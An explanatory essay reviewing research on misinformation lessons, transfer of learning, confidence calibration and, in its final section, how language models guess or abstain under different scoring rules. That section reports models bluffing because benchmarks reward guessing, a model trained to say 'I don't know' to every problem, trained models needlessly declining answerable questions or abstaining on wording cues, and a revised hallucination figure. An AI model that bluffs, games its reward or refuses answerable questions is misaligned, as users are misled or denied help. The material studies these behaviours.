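Short lessons often lower belief in true news as well as false news. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, gave people in the United States and India tips for spotting false stories. Americans who read the tips believed fewer mainstream and false headlines, but belief in the false ones fell more, so their discernment between the two rose by 26.5%. Some of that gain remained several weeks later. Discernment also rose in a highly educated online sample in India, but the gain had faded by the follow-up. The tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India, where the researchers delivered them in person.

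Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found the same side effect in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation. All three lowered belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible.

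Discernment can rise even if a lesson only makes readers more suspicious. Suppose readers accept 95% of true headlines and 60% of false ones, and a lesson then makes them slightly more suspicious of every headline. If their impressions of plausibility follow a bell curve, they might now accept 92% of true headlines and 50% of false ones. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, has risen from 35 points to 42, but the readers are no better at telling which headlines are true. Acceptance of true headlines fell less because most of them seemed so obviously true that a little extra suspicion made hardly any difference.

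AUROC avoids this problem if researchers calculate it from readers' ratings of how believable each headline is. A reader who becomes harder to convince would still rank the headlines in the same order, so AUROC stays the same.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used this kind of analysis in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* to re-examine five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. These online games teach people the tricks of misinformation by having them spread it. When the true and fake items were comparable, they found that players became no better at telling them apart and called more of both false. Earlier analyses had suggested that the games helped players detect fake news.

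*Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) later reported that players did improve if the game came with practice exercises and feedback. This makes sense because a player who learns only what deception looks like has no reason to accept more true stories. Feedback can show players which true stories they have wrongly rejected.

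The same objection could apply to Bihar, where the true health statements, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, were very well known. A rough check suggests that suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the results. In the invented example above, belief in true headlines drops about 70% as much as belief in false ones, measured in standard deviations as Amar and colleagues did. In Bihar after four months, the corresponding figure was 18% for health statements and 3% for political stories. The percentage we should expect depends on how obvious the true items are, so an analysis of the students' individual ratings would be more convincing. The results for trust in sources are less reassuring, because trust in reliable sources fell by half as much as distrust of unreliable ones rose, though the fall could be due to chance.

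Whether a lesson improves judgment or only makes people more suspicious may depend on what it tells them to do. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared several short lessons, including two on how to verify news, in an experiment with 1,336 people. Teaching people to look for clues within the story, such as odd formatting, made them more sceptical of both true and false news. Teaching them to consult outside sources, for example by reading laterally, increased their trust in true news and reduced their belief in false news.

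This is what we would expect if true and false stories often look alike. Somebody who searches a story for suspicious features will usually find a few even if it is true, and nothing on the page can settle whether it is. Checking other sources may turn up good reasons to believe it. In the German trial, too, the training could increase trust. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports that learning to search for claims raised people's trust in trustworthy sources, while learning to read laterally lowered their trust in untrustworthy ones.

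Tests in which people only rate headlines can miss this benefit, because they don't let anyone look elsewhere. *Measuring what matters* criticises a study of a misinformation game for expecting people to distrust an invented tweet about a worldwide rise in left-wing extremist groups. The magazine *Foreign Policy* had published an article with a very similar headline about far-right extremism. A reader who rejected that article for its tone would have been wrong, and a quick search would have shown that the magazine was credible.

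### When searching makes things worse

Checking other sources helps only if people find reliable ones. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, and some were encouraged to search online first. People who searched were more likely to believe the false articles. In the first experiment, searching made people about 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

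To find out why, Aslett and colleagues recorded what some people saw when they searched. Searching did harm mainly among those whose search engines returned low-quality results. When a false story is new or obscure, reliable outlets may not have written about it, so most pages that mention it repeat it. A reader who finds the same claim on several websites may take this for confirmation. Pasting the story's headline into the search box makes this more likely, because the best-matching pages are often copies of the story.

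Even an expert reader can have this kind of trouble. One of the historians Wineburg and McGrew observed tried to investigate minimumwage.com, but she split the name in two when she typed it into Google. All the results on the first page came from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got nothing useful, and went back to reading the site.

Fact-checkers usually look for information about the organisation behind a story, which may have a long public record even if the story appeared that morning. They also read down the list of search results before clicking on anything, and sometimes look at the second or third page. When Wineburg and McGrew asked who had paid for a lawsuit about teachers' job security, the students found a name faster than the fact-checkers did, but often took it from a partisan website without checking it elsewhere.

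Aslett and colleagues encouraged people to search but didn't train them to do it well, so their results don't show that lessons in lateral reading would do the same harm. The German trial is more reassuring because it taught people how to search for claims and found no evidence that this backfired. But that result applies to the news items as a whole, so training could help with most stories and still mislead people about the few that no reliable outlet has covered.

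## Which lessons reached new tasks, and which only raised test scores?

Some lessons have helped people with quite different tasks weeks or months later, but researchers seldom check for this. The most successful lessons taught a procedure, such as looking for evidence against a first guess, that people could apply to an unfamiliar problem. Feedback on confidence has mostly changed the overall level of people's ratings. Preparing students for one exam can raise their scores on it several times as much as on another exam in the same subject.

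### How far is far?

The psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci split transfer into nine dimensions in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* Six of them describe how the new situation differs from the lesson. The table applies these six to the earlier example of a student who practises confidence ratings on French vocabulary quizzes.

| What differs | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | German vocabulary | A rumour about the student's employer |
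| Place | The same classroom | At work |
| Time | The next day | A year later |
| Purpose | Another graded quiz | Deciding whether to look for a new job |
| Company | Alone | In a group of colleagues |
| Format | Written questions | A conversation |

A test can be far from the training in one row and near it in all the others. Feedback on general-knowledge questions didn't help people much with petroleum engineering questions, which had the same format and differed only in subject. Hartshorne and May's pupils, whose honesty varied so much from one test to the next, were tested in different settings on the same subject, if honesty counts as a subject.

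The other three dimensions concern what people carry over. One is whether they learned a fixed routine or a general principle. Another is whether researchers look for greater speed, greater accuracy or a better approach. The third is how much of the lesson people must remember without help. If a teacher says "use what you learned about confidence", students only have to carry out the skill, but at work they must also notice that the skill applies to the rumour.

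Psychologists have doubted for more than a century that people easily apply what they learn to new tasks. In the nineteenth century, many educators believed that Latin and geometry strengthened the mind for all other thinking, a view called formal discipline. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea on a small scale by training people to estimate the areas of rectangles. The trainees improved, but much less of the improvement carried over to other sizes and shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements.

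The psychologist Daniel Willingham made a similar case about critical thinking in 2007. In one experiment he cites, students read the solution to a problem about planting vegetables in rows, then tried to solve a problem about arranging a marching band with the same mathematical structure. Only 19% saw that they could use the solution they had just read. Willingham argues that people tend to notice what a problem is about, such as vegetables or musicians, and miss its underlying structure. Students can easily memorise advice like "consider other points of view", but they need to know a subject well to follow it.

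Experts have the same trouble outside their own field, and sometimes within it. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) note in *Debiasing Decisions* that weather forecasters who are well calibrated about rain are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like patients, change their minds about a treatment when someone describes it in terms of deaths instead of survivors.

Attempts to train basic mental abilities have had mixed results too. *Metacognition*, a review of research on thinking about one's own thinking, describes a meta-analysis of training in working memory, self-control and mental flexibility. Children improved at the ability they had practised but not at the others. A separate meta-analysis of adults suggested that gains can transfer to both similar and dissimilar tasks.

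### Gains that stay on the test

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test and began rewarding or penalising schools according to their results. Samples of its students also sat the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for them or their schools. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared results from the two tests in 1998. If students had learned more mathematics, scores should have risen on both tests, especially since Kentucky had partly modelled its test on the national one.

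| Kentucky, 1992 to 1996 | Gain on the state test | Gain on the national test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.61 standard deviations | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.52 standard deviations | 0.13 |

Scores improved about four times as much on the state test as on the national one. The gap was even larger in reading, where fourth-graders gained about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test in two years and nothing on the national test.

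Low effort can't easily explain the gap. Students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but the national test didn't count in 1992 either. Low effort would hide a real gain only if students tried less hard each time the test was given.

Chicago had a similar experience after 1996, when the city began to hold back students with low scores and put low-scoring schools on probation. The economist Brian Jacob found in 2005 that scores on the city's test rose sharply after the change, compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. Younger students showed no such improvement on a state test with no stakes. Jacob examined the individual questions and attributed the gains to skills specific to the city's test and to greater effort. Schools also spent less time on science and social studies, which didn't count toward these decisions.

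Teachers can produce a gap like this without cheating. Suppose every right-angled triangle on a state test has sides in the ratio 3:4:5. Students who memorise the ratio will get these questions right but get stuck when another test uses a different triangle. Suppose also that such predictable questions make up 40% of the state test and 10% of the national one, and that coaching raises students' success on them from 50% to 80%. The state score rises by 12 percentage points and the national score by 3, about the same ratio as in Kentucky.

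The students in this example have learned something, and some of it is useful on both tests, but the state score makes it look like much more. Koretz and several colleagues saw the same thing in a school district that replaced its mathematics test in the 1980s. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then returned to its old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to some of the current third-graders, who scored about half a school year lower than third-graders had when teachers were preparing them for it. Teachers had switched their preparation from the old test to the new one, and students were no better at mathematics than before.

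A test of confidence can be predictable in the same way. Ben, the imaginary student who wrote 60% beside every answer, looked well calibrated only because he got 60% of them right.

### Can feedback improve self-knowledge in general?

The same problem is central to a dispute over an attempt to teach people to judge their own accuracy. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019), 61 adults completed ten online sessions over one to five weeks. In the first and last sessions, they did two kinds of task: judging which of two images was brighter, and saying which of two images they had seen before. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high).

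In the eight sessions between, they practised only the brightness task, with 270 trials per session. The computer kept adjusting the difficulty so that everybody got about 75% right. One group of 29 earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, as measured by a version of the Brier score. The other 32 earned points for the difficulty they reached. The design was strong because both groups practised equally and received similar pay, and neither could improve its confidence ratings just by getting better at the task.

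The group given feedback on confidence became better calibrated, and the other group's calibration got slightly worse. The improvement carried over to the memory task, which neither group had practised. Carpenter and colleagues also measured discrimination, adjusted for how well people did the task. It improved in the feedback group on the brightness task, but the evidence on whether it improved on the memory task was inconclusive.

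Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, suspected that two features of the original experiment had produced these gains. First, people earned no points for their ratings until the second session, and other research had found that the prospect of a reward makes people state higher confidence. Second, the scoring treated a rating of 1 as certainty of being wrong. People would naturally use 1 for a pure guess, which is right half the time when there are two images to choose from.

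| Rating | Chance of being right, original scoring | Chance of being right, Rouy and colleagues' scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The group with feedback learned about this scoring at the start of the second session. Under the original scoring, someone who gets 75% right and rates every answer 2 has a Brier score of 0.36. Rating every answer 3 instead improves the score to 0.19, even though they have no better idea which answers are wrong. Since the computer also aimed for about 75% right on one of the two versions of the memory task, the same switch would improve their score there too. Calibration on the memory task may therefore have improved only because people kept giving higher ratings.

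Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They simulated people simply raising their confidence ratings, which improved calibration but made discrimination worse. Their actual participants' discrimination had improved. They also reported that confidence jumped in the first training session, while discrimination rose more gradually.

Rouy and colleagues re-analysed the original data and found that the improvement in discrimination came mostly at the start. It was significant between the first and second sessions, but from the second session on, the group with feedback improved no more than the other group, so the seven further training sessions seem to have added little or nothing.

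The researchers then repeated the experiment with points in every session and scoring that matched the instructions. After 18 people had finished, discrimination had not improved relative to the original comparison group. The data were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one, which met a stopping rule the researchers had set in advance. *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, the plan they registered beforehand, also named the two suspected flaws.

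The replication also has problems. Most of the 69 people who completed the first session dropped out or failed the researchers' checks, many because of technical faults. Rouy and colleagues had no new comparison group, so they used the one from 2019, which had earned no points in the first session. Their own participants may have started with better discrimination, perhaps because they were already earning points, and so had less room to improve. The replication also can't show which of the two flaws mattered more, but average confidence during training was about as high as in the original experiment despite the new scoring, which suggests that the points mattered more than the scale.

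Rouy and colleagues didn't dispute that calibration improved on the memory task, but the improvement no longer shows that people learned to notice their mistakes. They may have learned to use a rating scale differently. That is still useful, for example in helping two people who have to reach a decision together mean the same thing by "fairly sure".

*Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, a meta-analysis of 46 articles by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, still cites the original finding as evidence of transfer. It reports an average gain of 0.59 standard deviations, but that average combines confidence ratings with questionnaires in which people describe their own thinking. The smallest gain, 0.33, was in discrimination measured without any adjustment for performance.

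### Statistical rules for everyday problems

Suppose a woman has an excellent meal at a restaurant, goes back, and is disappointed. People often suggest that the chef has changed or that she expected too much. A statistician would add that one meal is a small sample. An outstanding meal was probably better than the restaurant's average, so the next one will probably be worse. This follows from the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples reflect the whole more reliably than small ones.

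Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tried teaching this principle in three ways, with lessons that took less than an hour. One group learned it in the abstract. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* explains that this can mean talking about urns of coloured balls and pointing out that larger samples give a better idea of what is in the urn. A second group worked through everyday problems and saw how the principle applied to each, and a third group did both.

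The abstract lesson and the examples each led people to use statistical reasoning more often and to reason better when they did, and the combination worked best. People who learned from examples in one area improved just as much in areas the examples hadn't covered. This is hard to reconcile with Thorndike and Woodworth's view, unless a shared principle counts as a shared element.

But these people took the test straight after the lesson, so they had a strong hint about what to use. In a later experiment, Fong and Nisbett taught the principle with examples from either sports or ability testing, and tested some people two weeks later. By then, these people did better in the area they had studied than in the other, but they still outperformed untrained people in both.

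The 1986 paper also includes a test without the hint. Researchers phoned students on a statistics course, some at the start of term and others at the end, and said they were doing a sports survey. Among other things, they asked why a baseball player who has a brilliant first season often does less well in his second. Students near the end of the course gave more statistical answers to some of the questions, though nothing about the call suggested a link to the course.

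Longer study can have broader effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, argue that psychologists had rejected formal discipline, the idea that studying one subject can improve reasoning in others, on fairly little evidence. They found that graduate training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical and methodological reasoning about everyday events, but training in chemistry did not. This is probably because psychologists and doctors constantly deal with messy evidence about people, while chemists can usually control their experiments. Students choose their own subjects, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

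At least one related finding has held up in a replication. People who read about an outspoken student called Linda often say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 1989, Franca Agnoli and David Krantz reduced this mistake by teaching people to draw overlapping circles for the two groups. In a 2022 master's thesis, Truong found that the lesson still carried over to new problems when participants didn't know its purpose.

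### A test that students didn't see coming

The strongest evidence that a short lesson can work without a reminder comes from a business school in Paris. It concerns confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

The lesson was a computer game in which players search for a missing neighbour and are tempted to look only for supporting evidence when they make decisions. After each level, they learn how biased their decisions were and practise on new problems. In one problem, a cake made with honey instead of sugar has turned out well, and players must find out whether the honey was responsible. The best test is to bake the cake again with sugar, changing nothing else.

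Morewedge and colleagues had already tested this game and another in the laboratory, along with instructional videos on the same biases. The games and videos both reduced bias on questionnaires for at least two months. The games, which included practice and personal feedback, generally did better. But after a lesson on bias, people can guess what the researchers want when they answer a questionnaire about it.

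Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed this clue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the game to graduate students, who chose when to play it. The students also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, some before playing and some after. The syllabus hadn't announced the case, a different teacher ran it, and nobody mentioned the game.

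In the case, each student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The potential winnings are a reason to race. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed and looks inconclusive on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without a failure. Students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launching in cold weather in 1986.

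Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. The rate was similar whether students had played the training game within the previous 11 days (57%) or six or seven weeks earlier (63%). The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gave the overall reduction as 29%, but the current abstract gives 19%, which matches these figures.

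The students chose their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trained students scored a little higher on a test of careful thinking, but the effect remained after allowing for this and for their grades. The gap was wider still, at 48% against 73%, among the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case. This is reassuring because students who chose similar dates are less likely to differ in other ways.

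A bigger problem is that the case has only one good answer, withdrawing. Students who had simply become more cautious would also have done better, just as people who distrust everything do well on a test full of hoaxes. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, which fits this explanation. But Sellier and colleagues analysed students' written reasons and concluded that the training had reduced one-sided testing of the idea that racing was safe, which counts against it. A second case in which the graphs favoured racing would have been a better check.

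Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for other studies of this kind. The 12 that met their standards all tested whether a reduction in bias lasted at least two weeks, but only the one in Paris tested whether it reached a genuinely different task. Korteling and colleagues thought that study's effect was too small to be substantial, partly because they misread the 19% as the share of students who showed any transfer, when it is how much less likely the trained students were to race.

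They also suggest that the students may have learned a "trick" (looking for evidence against an idea they are asked to test) without becoming less biased in general. That may well be true, but if students use the trick unprompted, weeks later and in a different subject, it seems worth teaching.

### What the successful lessons have in common

The table lists these studies alongside several from earlier sections. The delay is the time between the end of the lesson and the most distant test.

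| What people learned | Most distant test | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far their confidence was from their accuracy (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff) | New general-knowledge questions | 3 months to a year | Apparently less overconfident, but no better at noticing hard questions |
| How to earn points for well-matched confidence (Carpenter and colleagues) | A memory task | A few days | Better calibration, no clear gain in discrimination |
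| Material for Kentucky's state mathematics test | National mathematics test | None | About a quarter of the gain on the state test |
| Lateral reading or online searching (Germany) | A second set of news items | 2 weeks | No detectable advantage |
| Habits of good forecasting (Good Judgment Project) | Real world events | Up to a year | Brier scores 6% to 11% better |
| Statistics, in a university course (Fong and colleagues) | A phone survey about sports | None | More statistical answers to some questions |
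| Looking for evidence against an idea (Sellier and colleagues) | An unannounced business case | Up to 52 days | 59% chose the worse option, against 72% |
| Judging health claims and sources (Bihar) | Political news stories | 4 months | Discernment 0.31 standard deviations higher |

In the last four rows, people learned something to do when they meet a new question. For example, they learned to check how large a sample is, which helps in any subject because a larger sample is more informative. In the first two rows, they learned mainly that their numbers were too high or too low, which stops being useful when the questions get easier or harder.

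Practice on varied problems also seems to help. Fong and colleagues got the best results by combining the rule with examples, and the debiasing games generally did better than videos without practice. The length of training matters less consistently. The game in Paris took only about an hour and a half, and the forecasting course was shorter.

This pattern is only suggestive. The eight studies differ in their students, teachers and tests as well as in what they taught, and the most impressive results come from single trials. The German trial doesn't fit the pattern, since it also taught people something to do. The table may also leave out unsuccessful attempts. Korteling and colleagues suspect that researchers have tested other kinds of training for lasting effects, found nothing and never published the results.

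## What happens when a language model's tests penalise wrong guesses?

When a test penalises wrong guesses, a model that abstains when unsure can outscore one that guesses. Some models abstain more often when the question includes the penalty, though not often enough to earn the best score. Outside tests, people rarely state a penalty, and many models then answer questions that have no answer. Training can make models abstain more, but the trained models often start declining questions they could have answered.

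### Why guessing pays

In November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave three different wrong answers when asked what "PGGB" stands for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to introduce an argument about two stages of a model's development.

The errors start in pre-training. A model that assigns probabilities to text can also be used to judge whether statements are true, by accepting those it assigns a high probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing text is at least about twice its error rate when judging a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model that has never read someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and will often produce a wrong one.

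The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text sets a rough minimum for these errors, because it indicates how many birthdays are missing from the text. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. The problem would remain even if the text included many more examples of people admitting ignorance.

Developers can reduce these errors in post-training, but they also want high benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that feature on popular leaderboards and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one might favour bluffing, because its marking guide gives 5 or 6 points out of 10 to a fair reply with factual errors, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user.

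Two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first.

### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses L marks and a blank earns nothing. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

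p − (1 − p)L.

Suppose a test gives 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for no answer, and takes off L marks for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is p − (1 − p)L. This is more than zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the model should always guess. If the penalty is 1 mark, it should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 marks and 90% for a penalty of 9.

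Giving marks for blanks can create the same incentive as penalising errors. Massengill and Shuford's rule gives 0.75 marks for a blank and none for an error, which sets the same confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of 3 marks per error.

Researchers have usually applied penalties for wrong guesses only when marking, so the model could not take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Researchers can also use an open rubric to tell the model that errors carry no penalty and that it should make its best guess.

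When GPT-5-mini received that instruction, it declined only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier refusals had been sensible.

### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a technique that reduces errors. They chose a simple consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and otherwise abstains.

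They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025. The table shows average scores per question without and with the check.

| Model | Right answers only | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
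| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns imply that, with the check, GPT-5 gave about 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Ordinary accuracy reflects only the drop in right answers.

The middle column shows that the penalty reverses the incentive even if nobody tells the model about it. Telling the model about the penalty also lets it adjust. GPT-5 without the check scored 0.05 when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.18 when it was.

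Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps under an open rubric with no penalty, where GPT-5's score rose from 0.50 to 0.51. But this was a different technique, because the rubric included an instruction never to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The models were badly overconfident even when given the rule. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right.

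### Is following the rule honesty or exam technique?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. In their view, one advantage of open rubrics is that a model can guess when told to and hold back otherwise, much as people guess more in exams than in everyday life.

Guessing on request isn't dishonest, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine hasn't said whether a guess is welcome. A model that follows every rubric has shown that it can judge its own chances of being right and act on them. That is valuable, but it doesn't show what the model will do without a rubric, so in this respect an open rubric tests exam technique more than honesty.

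Many models aren't good at deciding when to leave a question blank either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with stated penalties on questions ranging from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. The models answered almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that they should mostly have abstained. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models "effectively penalty-blind", but that is too strong for the four models Kalai and colleagues tested, which abstained more as the threshold rose.

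Combining several steps may be part of the difficulty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models made better choices when they first answered, then estimated their confidence, then worked out the expected score. They also did better when researchers gave them the decision on its own.

Training with penalties helps, but it seems to teach a fixed level of caution more easily than the ability to adjust caution to the penalty. This is a little like Ben, who learned to write 60% beside every answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained models with 1 point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a deduction for an error. Models each trained with a single penalty did better than one model that had to adapt to many.

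### When nobody states a rule

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions without giving the models a marking rule. Some of the questions have no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The researchers also took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted the information needed to solve them.

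Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model withheld a definite answer. They also checked for needless abstention and found that most abstentions were appropriate.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, possibly because partial knowledge makes it harder to decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question about it, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct.

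Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, with the models they were built from. Reasoning training made the models more accurate but reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also declined in mathematics and science, where the models sometimes invented missing information. The models often expressed doubt in their working but not in their final answer.

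The rewards used in training are a plausible cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of post-training. Abstention improved in the early stages for most types of question, then got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits the argument about benchmarks, since "I don't know" also earns the same reward as a wrong answer in this kind of training.

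These models are now old, but later studies have found similar problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined seven reasoning models and found that, relative to how well they answered ordinary questions, they were worse at abstaining than related models without reasoning training. They also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

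*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on pictures paired with instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant any of several objects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models abstained less often as the researchers increased the amount of reasoning.

The models may have some of the information they need to decide when not to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising that a problem can't be solved, but don't state this in their answers. Similarly, the children who answered "Is a box louder than a knee?" later judged such questions to be silly.

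Instructions can also help. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a general instruction describing when a model should abstain. With it, models abstained more on unanswerable questions, and the share of abstentions that were inappropriate did not rise significantly. Developers could include such an instruction in their products so that users don't have to, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it would fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

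### Training models to abstain

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained small models on mathematics problems and gave partial credit for abstaining. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes failed. When "I don't know" earned 0.4 of the reward for a right answer, one model learned to give that answer to every problem. A model that always abstains gets the same reward every time, so further training doesn't move it back towards solving problems.

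Their solution gives extra weight to successes when they are rare. They also trained a single model for several levels of caution, each with its own sentence in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, switching from the boldest sentence to the most cautious cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%. The share of problems solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

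That is a very good trade-off for most purposes, but the model was still overconfident. The most cautious instruction came with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 80%. The figures imply that at most two-thirds of the answers the model gave under that instruction were right, so it would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every problem.

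The model also learned to follow instructions about caution in new subjects. Arora and colleagues gave it questions from AbstentionBench in fields such as history and medicine, and scored it from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and needless abstentions, where higher is better. The model scored 0.677 with the most cautious sentence in its prompt and 0.472 with a bolder one. A similar model without this training scored 0.590. We can't tell how cautious the trained model would be without such a sentence, because every prompt contained one.

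Other training methods have produced many needless refusals. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that researchers had trained to abstain. All three declined more of the unanswerable questions but also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, declined 395 answerable questions. Other models got 65.7% of those right on average, close to their 68.5% across all the answerable questions, so Trust-Align 3B wasn't mainly declining the hardest ones. Before the training, it would have got 43.2% of the 395 right. Some of the children trained to say "I don't know" similarly gave up correct answers.

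Merely offering an "Unknown" option can lead models to abstain on questions they might answer correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, answering at that accuracy is worthwhile when an error loses one point, but not when it loses three. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always responded that the question was unanswerable, which was a poor explanation for questions they could often get right.

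Models can also learn to abstain for the wrong reasons. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) trained models to decline questions that couldn't be answered from what was visible in a scene. Simple programs that read only the question did just as well. The trained models had apparently learned which wordings tended to appear in unanswerable questions, and gave the same answer to a question whatever the scene contained. This is the kind of score inflation that Koretz warned about. A better test would ask the same question about two scenes, only one of which contains the answer.

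### How often do current models guess?

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software engineering. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions to which the model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering only in part.

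In autumn 2026, the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 11% and 4%.

These figures don't mean 59% of Astra's answers are false. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that declines all 100 has a rate of zero.

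Developers may use "hallucination rate" to mean something else. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% on launch day. Neither figure is comparable with the 59%, which comes from a different test and a later model.

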